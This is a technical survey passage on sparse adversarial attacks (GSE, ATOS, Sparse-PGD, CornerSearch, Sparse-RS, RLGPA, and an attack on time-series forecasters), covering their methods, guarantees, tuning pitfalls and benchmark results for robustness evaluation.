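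For a fixed λ and a loss whose gradient changes smoothly, the inner optimisation is guaranteed only to approach a critical point, where the first-order conditions for a minimum hold. With a penalty on the count, a perturbation can meet these conditions just by having the best values for the rows it already uses, like the poor solution at which PGD settled in the four-output example. The guarantee also doesn't cover the extra controls that made a large difference on ImageNet, or networks of ReLU units, which don't meet the smoothness condition.

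Later tests of the homotopy attack found different success rates. Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta (2025), in *GSE*, ran it on 100 CIFAR-10 images and it always succeeded, though it took over eight minutes per image. Heshmati and colleagues used another CIFAR-10 network and report success rates of 63% when any wrong label would do and 51% for the hardest target label. The difference may come from the network, the tuning or the size of the changes allowed, so a low success rate for this attack is weak evidence that a model is robust until someone has tried other settings.

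### GSE and the square-root penalty

GSE uses the square-root penalty, also called the ½-quasinorm, to find clusters of pixels. When the objective above is applied to a single number y, the penalty sets y to zero if its magnitude is at most 1.5λ^(2/3). Just above that threshold, the result jumps to two thirds of y. With λ = 1, a value of 1.4 becomes 0 and a value slightly above 1.5 becomes about 1.

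Each pixel has its own λ. After every step, GSE marks the pixels it has changed, blurs the marks so that they spread to neighbouring pixels, and lowers λ wherever the blurred marks reach. Everywhere else, it leaves λ unchanged or raises it. Changing a pixel therefore makes its neighbours easier to change, and the perturbation grows in patches. After a set number of steps, GSE selects every pixel whose λ is below its starting value. It then drops the square-root penalty and optimises the perturbation on the selected pixels with a penalty on its Euclidean length, keeping it at exactly zero on all other pixels.

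On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, GSE changed an average of 42 pixels in 1.7 connected clusters, compared with 118 pixels in 7.5 clusters for StrAttack. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, it changed 1,629 pixels and StrAttack changed 7,265. Both attacks always succeeded.

Sadiku and colleagues prove that the second phase behaves exactly like ordinary accelerated gradient descent on the selected pixels, so it converges whenever that method does. They describe the selection as a heuristic, and it isn't designed to find the fewest pixels, because a pixel can be selected for being next to one that changed. GSE suits an attacker who wants a compact patch better than one with a strict limit on separate rows.

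### ATOS and overlapping groups

ATOS, the attack by Heshmati and colleagues that weighs three terms instead of imposing hard limits, uses another smooth count. Each group adds

1 − exp(−‖δᴳ‖² / 2w²),

where δᴳ is the part of the perturbation in that group and w is a width. Like the function in σ-zero, this is 0 for an untouched group and close to 1 for one with a large change. ATOS starts with a large w and halves it in stages, taking 200 gradient steps at each. At first the penalty behaves like a squared length and is convex, so it doesn't force an early choice of groups. As w shrinks, the penalty approaches the count.

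For groups that don't overlap, the penalty is convex if w is at least √n times the largest change in any entry, where n is the number of entries per group. A colour pixel has three entries that can change by at most 1, so w should start at about 1.73. After nine halvings it is 0.0034, slightly less than one level on the 0-to-255 colour scale. The penalty curves more sharply as w shrinks, so each halving cuts the largest safe step to about a quarter of its previous size. ATOS multiplies the penalty by w² so that it can use the same step size throughout.

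The changes still don't reach exactly zero during the run. ATOS rounds the finished image to whole colour levels, which removes every change smaller than half a level, or about 0.002. If the rounded image no longer fools the model, ATOS starts again with more weight on the attack loss. Sensor readings and time series may have no such levels, so anyone adapting ATOS to them has to choose a threshold, set the changes below it to zero, and retest the perturbation.

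With overlapping groups, the penalty encourages the attack to change neighbouring pixels. Suppose the groups are all the 4-by-4 windows in an image. A pixel away from the border belongs to 16 windows. Changing two distant pixels touches 32 windows, but changing two adjacent ones touches only 20.

When each group was a single pixel, ATOS needed 396 pixels to produce the hardest target label on an ImageNet ResNet-152, against 2,496 for PGD₀. But on a vision transformer, when any wrong label would do, ATOS needed more pixels than PGD₀, 211 against 170. The overlapping version of ATOS touched fewer windows than GSE on the ResNet-152 (998 against 1,392) but changed more pixels (666 against 558).

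Heshmati and colleagues prove that the optimisation converges to a critical point if the perturbations stay bounded and the objective meets certain technical conditions. The theorem covers a single objective with a fixed width. It doesn't show that the sequence of shrinking widths leads to the fewest groups, or that the attack still works after rounding.

### Checking the settings of a smooth count

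The main settings are the width (σ or w), the threshold and any weight on the count. The width has to suit the scale of the data. With σ = 0.001, a change of 1 in a colour value counts as 0.999, but if changes are capped at 0.05, a change at the cap counts as only 0.71. For a time series measured in thousands, the same σ would make the function almost completely flat. Rescaling the input so that the cap equals 1 avoids this problem. In the row version, σ should also grow with the number of entries per row, since longer rows have larger squared lengths.

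The starting threshold also needs care. σ-zero starts at 0.3 and lowers the threshold by at most 0.01 per iteration, so if each change is capped at 0.05, the attack would delete every change for about the first 25 iterations.

Many tiny nonzero rows are the clearest sign of bad settings. The evaluator can check for them by counting the rows whose largest change exceeds 0%, 1% and 10% of the cap. If the count drops from 400 to 12 between the first two levels, the attack has probably found a sparse solution but failed to set the other 388 rows to zero. To test this, the evaluator can delete the small rows, re-optimise the remaining 12 and test the model again. If the attack now fails, the small rows were contributing to it together, and the run needs a smaller width or a higher threshold from the start.

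If the width is too small, the attack fools the model early, but the row count then stays the same however long the run continues, because the approximate count is too flat to remove any rows. A reasonable remedy is to start with a larger width and reduce it in stages, as ATOS does.

### Why a binary mask has no useful gradient

A mask makes the choice of rows explicit. Write row i of the perturbation as

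δⁱ = mᵢ · pⁱ,

where mᵢ is 0 or 1 and pⁱ holds the values that the row takes when it is switched on. The cap applies only to p and the row limit only to m, so each constraint is easy to satisfy separately.

The loss has an ordinary gradient with respect to the values, but not with respect to the mask. Suppose an attack gives three rows scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 and switches on the two highest. Raising the third score to 0.59 changes neither the mask nor the loss. Raising it to 0.61 switches the third row on and the second off. The derivative of the loss with respect to each score is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined where two rows swap, so gradient descent would never change the scores.

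Switching a row off also prevents the attack from improving its values. If mᵢ = 0, changing pⁱ has no effect on δ, so the gradient with respect to pⁱ is zero. The attack may later reject the row because its values are poor.

### Perturbation factorisation

The attack by Fan and colleagues makes its switches continuous, so it can compute a derivative for each one by multiplying the loss gradient at the corresponding entry by that entry's magnitude. Further constraints push the switches back towards 0 and 1.

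These constraints rely on a geometric fact. N switches are all 0 or 1 exactly when they lie both in the box [0, 1]ᴺ and on the sphere

Σ (zᵢ − ½)² = N/4.

Inside the box, each term in this sum is at most ¼, so the total reaches N/4 only if every term equals ¼, which means every switch is 0 or 1. With two switches, the box is a square and the sphere is the circle through its four corners.

The attack keeps one copy of the switches in the box and another on the sphere. It uses ADMM, which StrAttack also uses, to pull the switches towards both copies and towards the required total. Every switch starts on and every magnitude starts at zero, so that each entry is equally likely to be selected. The attack then alternates between 2,000 gradient steps on the magnitudes and 2,000 on the switches, for up to ten rounds.

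Fan and colleagues set the number of switches to roughly match the counts of other attacks, then compared the size of the changes. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, their method changed an average of 539 colour values, with a largest change of 0.064. StrAttack changed a similar number, 543, but its largest change was 0.087. Fan and colleagues' method may be numerically unstable, as Sadiku and colleagues could not reproduce its ImageNet results because numbers overflowed during the ADMM updates.

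Fan and colleagues add a group penalty on the switches to cluster the changes into regions, but the hard limit still applies to single colour values. With one switch for each row, the limit would apply to rows instead.

### Sparse-PGD

The attack Sparse-PGD, by Zhong and Liu, always evaluates the model with a binary mask. It stores a continuous score for each pixel and substitutes an artificial derivative for the missing one. Each iteration works as follows:

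1. Pass the scores through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, then switch on the κ highest pixels and switch off the rest.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the resulting perturbation.
3. Move the values p by a fixed step in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip them to their bounds.
4. Move the scores as though step 1 had consisted of the sigmoid alone.
5. If the mask has not changed for three iterations in a row, replace all the scores with random ones.

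In step 4, a pixel's score rises if its gradient and its stored values have the same sign overall, since switching the pixel on should then raise the loss. This estimate is a linear approximation, so it can be wrong for a large change. But the scores carry over between iterations, so a useful pixel's score can build up gradually.

The four-output example shows the benefit. At the poor solution (B = 0.6, C = 0.8), small adjustments to B or C don't reduce the error, but raising A would. Suppose A's stored value is positive and the values of the selected inputs settle before each change of mask. A's score then rises at every iteration while the scores of B and C stay constant, until A replaces one of them. If A replaces C, the attack has found the exact solution. If A replaces B, output 4 is too low, so B's score rises until B is selected again. C's score never rises, so the scores of A and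 B eventually both exceed C's, and the attack selects A and B.

The argument depends on A having a positive stored value, so the choice of gradient in step 3 matters. With the true gradient, which Zhong and Liu call the sparse gradient, A's value doesn't change while A is switched off. If its random starting value is negative, A looks harmful and its score falls. The unprojected gradient leaves out the binary mask when updating the values, so the attack improves A's value even while A is off. Its formula multiplies the gradient by the sigmoid of each score, but the sigmoid is always positive and step 3 uses only the sign, so the update is the same as ordinary PGD on every pixel's stored values.

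Neither gradient is always better. The table shows robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 for three of the models compared earlier, with a limit of 20 pixels.

| Model | PGD₀ | Sparse-PGD, sparse gradient | Sparse-PGD, unprojected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against changes of limited Euclidean length | 17.2 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Trained against changes with a limited sum of absolute values | 37.1 | 18.1 | 18.6 |
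| Trained against PGD₀ | 56.0 | 9.9 | 21.6 |

The sparse gradient refines the values of the current pixels, and the unprojected gradient updates the others in case they are selected later. Sparse-AutoAttack combines both versions of Sparse-PGD with a random search. Sparse-PGD is also fast enough to use for training robust models.

In a comparison by Cinà and colleagues, σ-zero was usually stronger than Sparse-PGD. On the adversarially trained ImageNet model in their table above, with a limit of 100 colour values, σ-zero succeeded on 78.8% of images and the two versions of Sparse-PGD on about 66%. But the limit counted single colour values, while Sparse-PGD normally uses one mask entry for all three channels of a pixel. The result therefore doesn't show which attack is stronger when the limit counts pixels or larger rows.

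### One switch for a whole group

Extending Sparse-PGD to larger rows requires only a different mask. If the attacker may change whole lines of an image, each line has one score and one on/off mask value, and the attack copies the mask value to every pixel in the line. The gradient for a line's score is the sum of its pixels' contributions. The same approach would work if each row were a time series, a sensor or a node in a graph.

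For patches, each position has a switch, and the attack stamps a pattern, such as a 3-by-3 square, at every position that is on. A pixel covered by two patches is treated the same as a pixel covered by one. Because patches can overlap, the number of switches that are on may exceed the smallest number of patches needed to cover the changed pixels. Zhong and Liu found that the difference was under 5% on average for fewer than five 3-by-3 patches on CIFAR-10. Overlaps can make the attack use less than its full limit, but they can't make it exceed the limit.

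Changing one line of 32 pixels reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 93.9% to 1.0%, while a random search with the same limit reduced it to 22.5%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, changing one line reduced accuracy from 83.0% to 5.2%, compared with 54.8% for random search. Gradients appear to help a lot when each row contains many numbers, because a random search has to guess all those values as well as choose the row.

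A magnitude cap only changes the bounds on p. In another test on the same ImageNet subset, Zhong and Liu let the attack place one circular pattern of 208 pixels. Sparse-AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 44.2% with a cap of 8/255 and to 8.8% with a cap of 64/255.

### When the mask stops changing

In perturbation factorisation, a switch that finishes between 0 and 1 is a problem because rounding it alters the perturbation. For example, a switch of 0.4 multiplied by a magnitude of 0.5 gives a change of 0.2. Rounding the switch up increases the change to 0.5, and rounding it down removes the change. An evaluator should round the switches, check that their total is within the limit, and then test the model. If many switches are fractional, the penalties that pull them towards the box and the sphere are too weak or the run is too short.

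In Sparse-PGD, the mask can stop changing while the attack is still failing. One cause is a step size too small to change the ranking of the scores. Another is that the sigmoid saturates. Its slope is 0.25 at a score of 0 but only 0.000045 at a score of 10, so a row's very high score barely changes even when the gradient favors lowering it. Random resets get the mask changing again, and recording how many of its entries change per iteration shows whether the attack depends on the resets.

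A mask that changes at almost every iteration is also a bad sign, because the attack drops newly selected rows before it can find good values for them. The score steps may be too large or the resets too frequent. Zhong and Liu normally reset after three unchanged iterations, but they wait for ten when the attack has only 20 iterations, since frequent resets would leave too little time to improve the values.

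## Searching over rows directly

The attacks described so far mostly use a gradient to decide which rows to change. An attack can also change some rows, run the model, and keep the change if the result is better. This needs only the model's outputs, so a black-box attacker can do it. It also suits an evaluator who has gradients but suspects they are misleading, and it works best when the row limit is small. The work is usually measured in evaluations, or queries, each of which runs the model on one input. A step that also computes a gradient takes about three times as much computation.

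### Greedy selection

Greedy selection tests every row separately, keeps the one that raises the loss most, and repeats with the remaining rows until it has chosen κ rows. For a colour pixel, it can test the eight extreme colours, in which each channel is either 0 or 1. Choosing ten of 1,024 pixels then takes about 82,000 evaluations. But a long row, such as a time series of 24 values, has nearly 17 million combinations of extreme values, so even testing a single row requires a faster way to set its values.

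If a gradient is available, it can narrow the search. *Stochastic sparse adversarial attacks* (Césaire, Schott and colleagues, 2020) uses it to pick one colour value to raise and one to lower. The paper's attack, VFGA, then tries ten random step sizes for each and keeps the best result. VFGA fooled a CIFAR-10 network on every image, using about 99 evaluations per image and changing a median of 11 colour values.

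Greedy selection never removes a row it has chosen, which can weaken the attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested GreedyPixel, an attack that ranks the pixels once, by the gradient at the original image, and sets them in that order. With a limit of 20 pixels, it left nine robust CIFAR-10 models with accuracies of 48% to 69%. A random search that could swap pixels left them with 6% to 18%. But GreedyPixel doesn't re-rank the remaining pixels after each choice, so a full greedy search might do better.

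### Diminishing returns

Greedy selection has a guarantee if the rows have diminishing returns. Let f(S) be the largest increase in the score that the attacker can achieve by changing only rows in S. Adding a row to S never lowers f, because the attacker can leave that row alone. The function is submodular if a row never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it:

f(X ∪ {i}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {i}) − f(Y), whenever Y contains X but not i.

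Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978), in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions*, proved that greedy selection then achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible increase with κ rows. At any step, adding all κ rows of the best set would close the remaining gap between greedy's result and the best one. With diminishing returns, at least one of those rows must close at least 1/κ of the gap by itself, and greedy picks a row that does at least as well. Each step therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/κ of the gap, and κ steps leave at most (1 − 1/κ)^κ of the original gap, which is less than 1/e. The guarantee is 75% for two rows and 65% for ten.

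Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, improve on this by trying every choice of starting rows and completing each one greedily. With κ = 10, trying every first row raises the guarantee from 65% to 69%, and trying every first pair raises it to 73%. Each step multiplies the computation by roughly d, and Nemhauser and Wolsey prove that no algorithm with the same order of computation can guarantee more.

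Greedy selection can fail even when a successful attack exists. If the attacker needs an increase of 1 and the best attack achieves 1.2, greedy selection is only guaranteed to achieve at least 0.76. But if f is submodular and greedy selection achieves less than 63% of the increase needed, the guarantee implies that no attack on κ rows can succeed.

The guarantee can fail when rows work only in combination. Suppose a controller adds the median of sensors 1, 2 and 3 to a tenth of sensor 4's reading. All four sensors read 20, and the attacker can raise any two of them by up to 100. Raising sensor 1, 2 or 3 alone leaves the median at 20, so greedy selection starts with sensor 4 and gains 10. Raising a second sensor then adds nothing. Raising sensors 1 and 2 together would have gained 100, so greedy selection gets 10% of the best result instead of at least 75%.

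Few realistic models are known to have diminishing returns. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, prove the property for two simplified text classifiers, where each row is a word that the attacker can replace. One is a convolutional network whose windows over the text don't overlap and whose final weights are nonnegative, and the attacker may use only replacements that don't lower any filter's response. The other is a recurrent network that carries a single number from word to word, with positive weights and a concave activation function, which rules out ReLU. The proof doesn't cover one of the models they attacked, a recurrent network with 512 hidden units.

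Their own attack partly allows for interactions. It uses the gradient to pick five words, then tests combinations of replacements for them. When it could replace 20% of the words in a news article, it fooled a fake-news detector 45.4% of the time, compared with 28.4% for ordinary greedy selection, and was about five times as fast. Interactions may not explain the whole gain. The detector's output was slightly random, and Lei and colleagues point out that the effect of five replacements is easier to detect through this noise than the effect of one.

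### Choosing nodes in a graph

Ma and colleagues derive diminishing returns for attacks on graph neural networks. Their attacker knows the graph but cannot see the model's parameters or predictions. The attacker chooses a few nodes and adds the same small change to each one's features, aiming to make the model misclassify as many nodes as possible.

The derivation first assumes that every ReLU unit is on with the same probability, independently of the others. Averaged over the units, the model's output is then linear in the node features. The influence of node i on node j is Bⱼᵢ, the probability that a random walk from j ends at i, with one step per layer of the network. The model misclassifies node j if

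Σ Bⱼᵢ > θⱼ, summed over the chosen nodes i.

The threshold θⱼ is the model's margin on node j divided by how strongly the change pushes that node towards a wrong class. Choosing the nodes is a form of influence maximisation, the problem of deciding whom to persuade first so that an idea spreads as far as possible. Ma and colleagues prove that this choice is NP-hard even if the attacker knows every threshold.

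Fixed thresholds also rule out diminishing returns. If a node has a threshold of 0.5 and two neighbours that each have an influence of 0.3 on it, changing one neighbour does nothing, but then changing the other flips the node. The output of the triangle network behaves the same way. The second assumption is therefore that the thresholds are random, and that larger positive values are never more likely than smaller ones. For example, if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, each neighbour raises the probability of a flip by 0.3. More generally, each extra unit of influence raises that probability by no more than the unit before it, so the expected number of misclassified nodes is submodular. The thresholds don't have to be independent.

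The resulting attack needs no model evaluations. On the Cora citation network, where the attacker could not use the best-connected 10% of nodes, it cut the accuracy of a standard graph network from 85.5% to 68.8%. Choosing nodes at random cut accuracy to 77.6%, and choosing the best-connected of the allowed nodes cut it to 73.4%. An earlier heuristic with no theoretical guarantee cut it to 70.0%, so the new attack improved on that heuristic by only about a point.

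To check the second assumption, Ma and colleagues trained the network 1,000 times and estimated the thresholds for a sample of nodes. For most of them, larger positive thresholds were less common, as assumed. However, the guarantee applies to the average over many trained models, and an attacker faces only one.

*GAIM* drops the requirement that every node receive the same change. It trains a simple linear model as a stand-in for the target, computes a separate change for each candidate node, and scores the node by how many nearby nodes that change could push into the same wrong class.

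### CornerSearch

Croce and Hein considered repeated greedy selection for images but rejected it as too expensive and too dependent on its first choices. Their attack, CornerSearch, tests single pixels only once:

1. Replace each pixel in turn with each of the eight extreme colours and record the model's scores. Stop if one of these changes fools the model.
2. For each wrong class, rank the changes by how close they bring that class's score to the correct class's score, or how far above it. Make one more ranking for wrong classes in general.
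3. Draw two changes at random from the top 100 of a ranking, favouring those near the top, and test them together. Do this 1,000 times for each ranking.
4. If nothing has worked, draw three changes at a time, then four, and so on up to 50.

The probability of drawing a change falls steadily down the ranking, and the first change is 199 times as likely to be drawn as the hundredth. The draws don't depend on earlier results, so a computer can test them in large batches. A full run on a CIFAR-10 image still takes nearly 500,000 evaluations.

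In 2019 CornerSearch was the strongest sparse attack on CIFAR-10. It changed a median of 2 pixels, compared with 12 for SparseFool, and it also beat PGD₀ in the 10-pixel test described earlier (2.2% robust accuracy against 7.0%). On the larger images of Restricted ImageNet, it changed a median of 50 pixels, compared with 101 for SparseFool, but took about 55 times as long. Its main weakness is the initial ranking. A pixel that matters only in combination with others ranks low, and the attack never tries it if it falls outside the top 100.

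### Sparse-RS

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, do without the initial test of every pixel. Their random search works as follows:

1. Choose κ pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour.
2. Restore some of them to their original colours and change the same number of new pixels instead, again to random extreme colours.
3. Keep the new set only if it improves the loss.
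4. Repeat, swapping fewer pixels as the run goes on, until the model errs or the evaluations run out.

Every candidate changes κ pixels, so the attack needs no projection. Step 3 is essential. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* considers a simplified case with 1,024 pixels and a limit of 20 changed pixels, in which the attack succeeds once it finds any 10 of 50 helpful pixels. A blind search that accepts every swap would succeed at most about once in 70 million steps, while one that keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps.

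On ImageNet, with 50 pixels and 10,000 evaluations, Sparse-RS raised the error rate of a VGG network to 98.2%. PGD₀ reached 87.0% with full access to gradients, and CornerSearch reached 82.0% with a budget of 600,000 evaluations. When the limit was 50 colour values instead of pixels, Sparse-RS reached 92.8% and VFGA 58.8%. VFGA is more convenient for finding the minimum number of changes, because it adds values until the model errs. Sparse-RS needs κ in advance, so the evaluator has to run it at several values of κ to find the minimum. Césaire and colleagues spent several hours finding the smallest κ at which Sparse-RS fooled a network on every CIFAR-10 image.

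Random search can also be useful when the evaluator owns the model but can't easily differentiate it. Croce and colleagues tested two handwritten-digit classifiers that run an optimisation with 1,000 repetitions for every prediction. Differentiating through this optimisation required too much computation. With a limit of 12 pixels, the best earlier attacks had produced error rates of 31% and 28%. Sparse-RS raised them to 55% and 51%, although on only 100 images.

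For a linear score with on/off inputs, Croce and colleagues also calculate how long the search takes if it swaps one row at a time. To find κ rows that all belong to the m most useful ones, it needs on average

κ(d − κ) · Σ 1 / ((κ − i)(m − i)) evaluations, with i running from 0 to κ − 1.

With κ = 10 and d = 1,024, this is about 320 evaluations if any ten of the best 100 rows are good enough, but about 15,700 if the attacker needs exactly the best ten. Testing each input once and sorting the results would find those ten with about a thousand evaluations. Random swaps are therefore efficient only when many supports are good enough.

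### Combining random search with gradients

Gradient attacks can fail badly on models trained to resist them. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares Sparse-RS with Sparse-PGD, the gradient attack that learns a mask, on two CIFAR-10 models trained against Sparse-PGD. With a limit of 20 pixels, the better version of Sparse-PGD left robust accuracies of 75.0% and 80.5%, while Sparse-RS left 35.2% and 61.4%. Using only Sparse-PGD would have overstated the first model's robust accuracy by about 40 percentage points.

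On ImageNet, the comparison between Sparse-RS and Sparse-PGD depends on the row limit. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for Sparse-RS, then for the better version of Sparse-PGD.

| Model | κ = 20 | κ = 50 | κ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 20.0 / 23.9 | 5.3 / 3.7 | 1.7 / 0.3 |
| ResNet-18, robust | 12.7 / 14.4 | 6.5 / 5.3 | 4.1 / 1.3 |
| ResNet-50, robust (Salman) | 19.8 / 27.2 | 9.5 / 10.5 | 5.7 / 4.5 |
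| ResNet-50, robust (Wong) | 17.9 / 21.4 | 9.3 / 10.6 | 6.8 / 4.8 |
| XCiT transformer, robust | 51.2 / 48.0 | 40.3 / 30.5 | 34.0 / 15.8 |

Sparse-RS, which uses random search, is stronger than the other attack on four of the five models at 20 pixels and on none at 100. Both attacks ran for 10,000 steps, which took Sparse-RS about a third as much computation, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap at 100 pixels.

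Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), which the same study proposes, uses the gradient to choose candidate swaps but accepts a swap only if it improves the loss. It loosely follows the gradient's ranking of pixels to add and more closely follows its ranking of pixels to drop. On the four robust ImageNet models, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.63 to 0.65 for dropping a pixel but about 0.1 for adding one. Once GRS has proposed a pixel, it doesn't propose that pixel again until it has accepted a swap, which keeps it from returning to a few pixels with large but misleading gradients.

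GRS was stronger than sparse-AutoAttack, or within one percentage point of it, on 17 of 18 main settings. It used the equivalent of at most 30,000 evaluations per image, while sparse-AutoAttack used up to 70,000. GRS also matched or beat Sparse-RS on the two models trained against Sparse-PGD, even though the gradient appeared to be no help there in every measurement of single swaps. The study does not explain this result.

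### Attacks that see only the decision

Some attackers see only the model's final label, so changing more rows of a clean input gives them no useful feedback, because the label usually stays the same until the attack succeeds. Decision-based sparse attacks therefore start from a heavily changed input that already has the wrong label, such as a real picture from the target class. They restore parts of the original and undo any restoration that brings back the correct label or, in a targeted attack, loses the target label. The number of changes never rises, and the attacker can stop at any time with a working attack.

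The order in which an attack restores inputs can greatly affect how many stay changed. Suppose a vertex-cover network represents a star, in which one central vertex has edges to five outer ones, and the attack starts with all six inputs changed. If it restores the central input first, it must keep all five outer inputs changed, although changing the central input alone would have been enough.

Restoring one value at a time is also slow, since a standard ImageNet image has 150,528 values. *RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) restores groups instead. A typical group contains 0.2% of the values that are still changed, so the groups shrink as the attack proceeds. The attack forms new groups after at most 32 tests. It can test the smallest changes first, the groups with the largest average change first, or the groups whose values it has restored most successfully before. A small neural network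 sets the order and the group size, and is trained by reinforcement learning as the attack moves from image to image.

The table compares RLGPA with SparseEvo, an earlier attack that evolves a mask of the values to keep. It shows how often each attack succeeded within the given limits on evaluations and on the share of colour values changed.

| Model and goal | Evaluations | Values changed | RLGPA | SparseEvo |
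|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet18, chosen label | 1,000 | 5% | 24% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet18, chosen label | 2,000 | 1% | 61% | 25% |
| ImageNet ResNet50, chosen label | 10,000 | 0.5% | 27% | 11.5% |
| ImageNet ResNet50, chosen label | 20,000 | 0.5% | 75.5% | 29% |
| ImageNet ViT, chosen label | 20,000 | 0.5% | 73% | 15.5% |
| ImageNet ViT, any wrong label | 2,000 | 0.5% | 51.5% | 74% |
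| ImageNet ViT, any wrong label | 5,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 30% |

RLGPA is much stronger than SparseEvo when it is allowed many evaluations and can change very few values, but SparseEvo can be better when evaluations are scarce. Even 0.5% of an ImageNet image is about 750 colour values, or at least 250 pixels. When the attack on the ResNet50 had to produce a chosen label by changing only 0.1% of the values, RLGPA succeeded 3.5% of the time after 20,000 evaluations, while σ-zero, which uses gradients, succeeded 60.5% of the time. So a model that withstands a label-only attack may still be easy to fool for someone who knows its parameters.

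RLGPA's results depend more on regrouping than on its learned scheduler. In a test on 100 CIFAR-10 images, the full attack changed a median of 24.5 values. Replacing the scheduler with a rule that always tests the groups with the best record first raised the median to 25.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. Keeping the same groups throughout raised it to 128. An evaluator could probably get most of the benefit from regrouping and a simple record of past restorations.

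*SegPAR* (2026) extends decision-based sparse attacks to image segmentation, where the model labels every pixel, and organises its search around the classes in the image.

### How the cost grows

The table compares how many evaluations it takes to choose 10 rows out of 1,024 and 50 out of 50,176, the number of pixels in a standard ImageNet image. The figures for random swaps come from the linear formula above, so they show how the number of evaluations grows rather than how many would be needed for a neural network.

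| Method | 10 of 1,024 rows | 50 of 50,176 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection, eight tests per row | 82,000 | 20 million |
| CornerSearch, first step only | 8,200 | 401,000 |
| Random swaps, a tenth of the rows useful | 310 | 2,300 |
| Random swaps, 100 rows useful | 320 | 191,000 |

The number of evaluations in greedy selection grows with κ times d. In CornerSearch's first step it grows only with d, but the sampling that follows adds at most 1,000 evaluations per ranking for every extra row. For random swaps, it depends mostly on how many rows are useful. If the number of useful rows grows in proportion to the input size, a larger input adds almost no evaluations, and the total grows slightly faster than κ. If there are always 100 useful rows, finding 50 of them in an ImageNet-sized input takes far more than the 10,000 evaluations that Sparse-RS usually gets.

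Decision-based attacks start with a large perturbation and shrink it, so they need more evaluations to reach a smaller row limit. If every restoration succeeded, RLGPA with its standard groups would need about 2,650 evaluations to go from changing every value in an ImageNet image to changing 0.5% of them. In a test on 100 images with a chosen target label, the median number of changed values reached 0.5% after about 11,500 evaluations.

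## A complete worked case: attacking a forecast through other time series

The attack by Liu and colleagues changes the forecast of one time series by altering others. It has two versions. The first computes an ordinary PGD perturbation and keeps only κ rows. The second learns a mask, as Sparse-PGD does, but draws it at random. Because the tested models forecast only ten series, an evaluator can also try every set of rows.

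### The attacker's problem

A forecaster reads the last T values of d series and predicts the next τ values of each. The models that Liu and colleagues mainly study are probabilistic, meaning that they output a distribution over future values instead of a single prediction. The attacker chooses a set I of target series, a quantity χ that depends only on the future of those series, and a false value v for it. For example, χ could be one customer's electricity use in the last hour of tomorrow's forecast, and v could be twice what the model would otherwise predict. The attacker's problem is

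minimise F(δ) = ‖E[χ(z)] − v‖²

subject to |δᵢₜ| ≤ η for every entry, s(δ) ≤ κ, and δⁱ = 0 for every series i in I.

Here z is the future values of all the series, and E is the average over the model's forecast distribution for the altered input x + δ. This average has no closed form, so the attack estimates it and its gradient from sampled forecasts.

Liu and colleagues say the row limit makes the problem intractable, and they call it NP-hard in a remark, but they don't prove it. NP-hardness follows from the earlier results on sparse least squares. Suppose a forecaster predicts each target series as a weighted sum of the latest values of the other series, and the attacker wants to move many targets by chosen amounts. Then F is the squared error ‖Aδ − b‖², and minimising it under a cap and a row limit is NP-hard.

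That argument needs many targets, but in the experiments on electricity and taxi data the only target is one series at one time step. For a linear forecaster, an attacker can solve this case by sorting the series by how far each could move the forecast towards v and choosing the top κ. Perturbing those series can either bring the forecast exactly to v or get it as close as any κ series can. For neural networks the problem is NP-hard even with one target, because the vertex-cover networks used earlier have only one output.

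### Dense PGD and a single truncation

The deterministic attack works as follows:

1. Start from δ = 0 and run PGD on F, clipping every entry to the cap but ignoring the row limit.
2. For each series outside I, add up the absolute values of its changes.
3. Keep the κ series with the largest sums, and set all the others, including the target series, to zero.

Liu and colleagues present steps 2 and 3 as the exact solution to a projection problem, finding the nearest perturbation that changes at most κ series. They use Euclidean distance, so the series should be ranked by sums of squares. That ranking can differ from the one they use, as the rows (3, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) showed. The mistake probably matters little when most of the changed entries have reached the cap, since both rankings then effectively count those entries.

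The order of the steps may do more harm. As printed, the algorithm lets PGD change the target series' own history in step 1 and removes that change only in step 3. A series' own past usually strongly influences its forecast, so the attack PGD finds can depend on a change that is later removed.

Suppose the forecast for series 1 rises by 1 for each unit added to its own history, and by 0.3 for each unit added to series 2 or series 3. The attacker wants a rise of 0.5 but may change only one series (κ = 1), by at most η = 0.5. PGD's small gradient steps change the three series in proportion to their effects, so it reaches the target with changes of about 0.42, 0.13 and 0.13. Zeroing the changes to series 1 and one of the others leaves a rise of 0.04, whereas moving series 2 alone to the cap would have given 0.15.

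Holding the target series at zero throughout step 1 fixes this. The attack also needs a second PGD run to correct the values of the κ series it keeps, as with any single truncation.

### Drawing the rows at random

The probabilistic attack learns a distribution over perturbations. With probability rᵢ, row i takes values from a Gaussian whose mean and spread the attack learns, and otherwise the whole row is zero. (The paper's text calls rᵢ the probability that the row is zero, but its formula uses rᵢ as the probability that the row is nonzero.) The attack draws a standard normal number uᵢ and gives the row its Gaussian values if uᵢ ≤ Φ⁻¹(rᵢ), where Φ⁻¹(r) is the number that a standard normal draw falls below with probability r. The rows are independent, and the attack sets the target series' row to zero in each draw. It tries to minimise the average of F over the draws.

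The probabilities come from positive weights γᵢ, one per series:

rᵢ = κ √γᵢ / ( √d · √Σγⱼ ).

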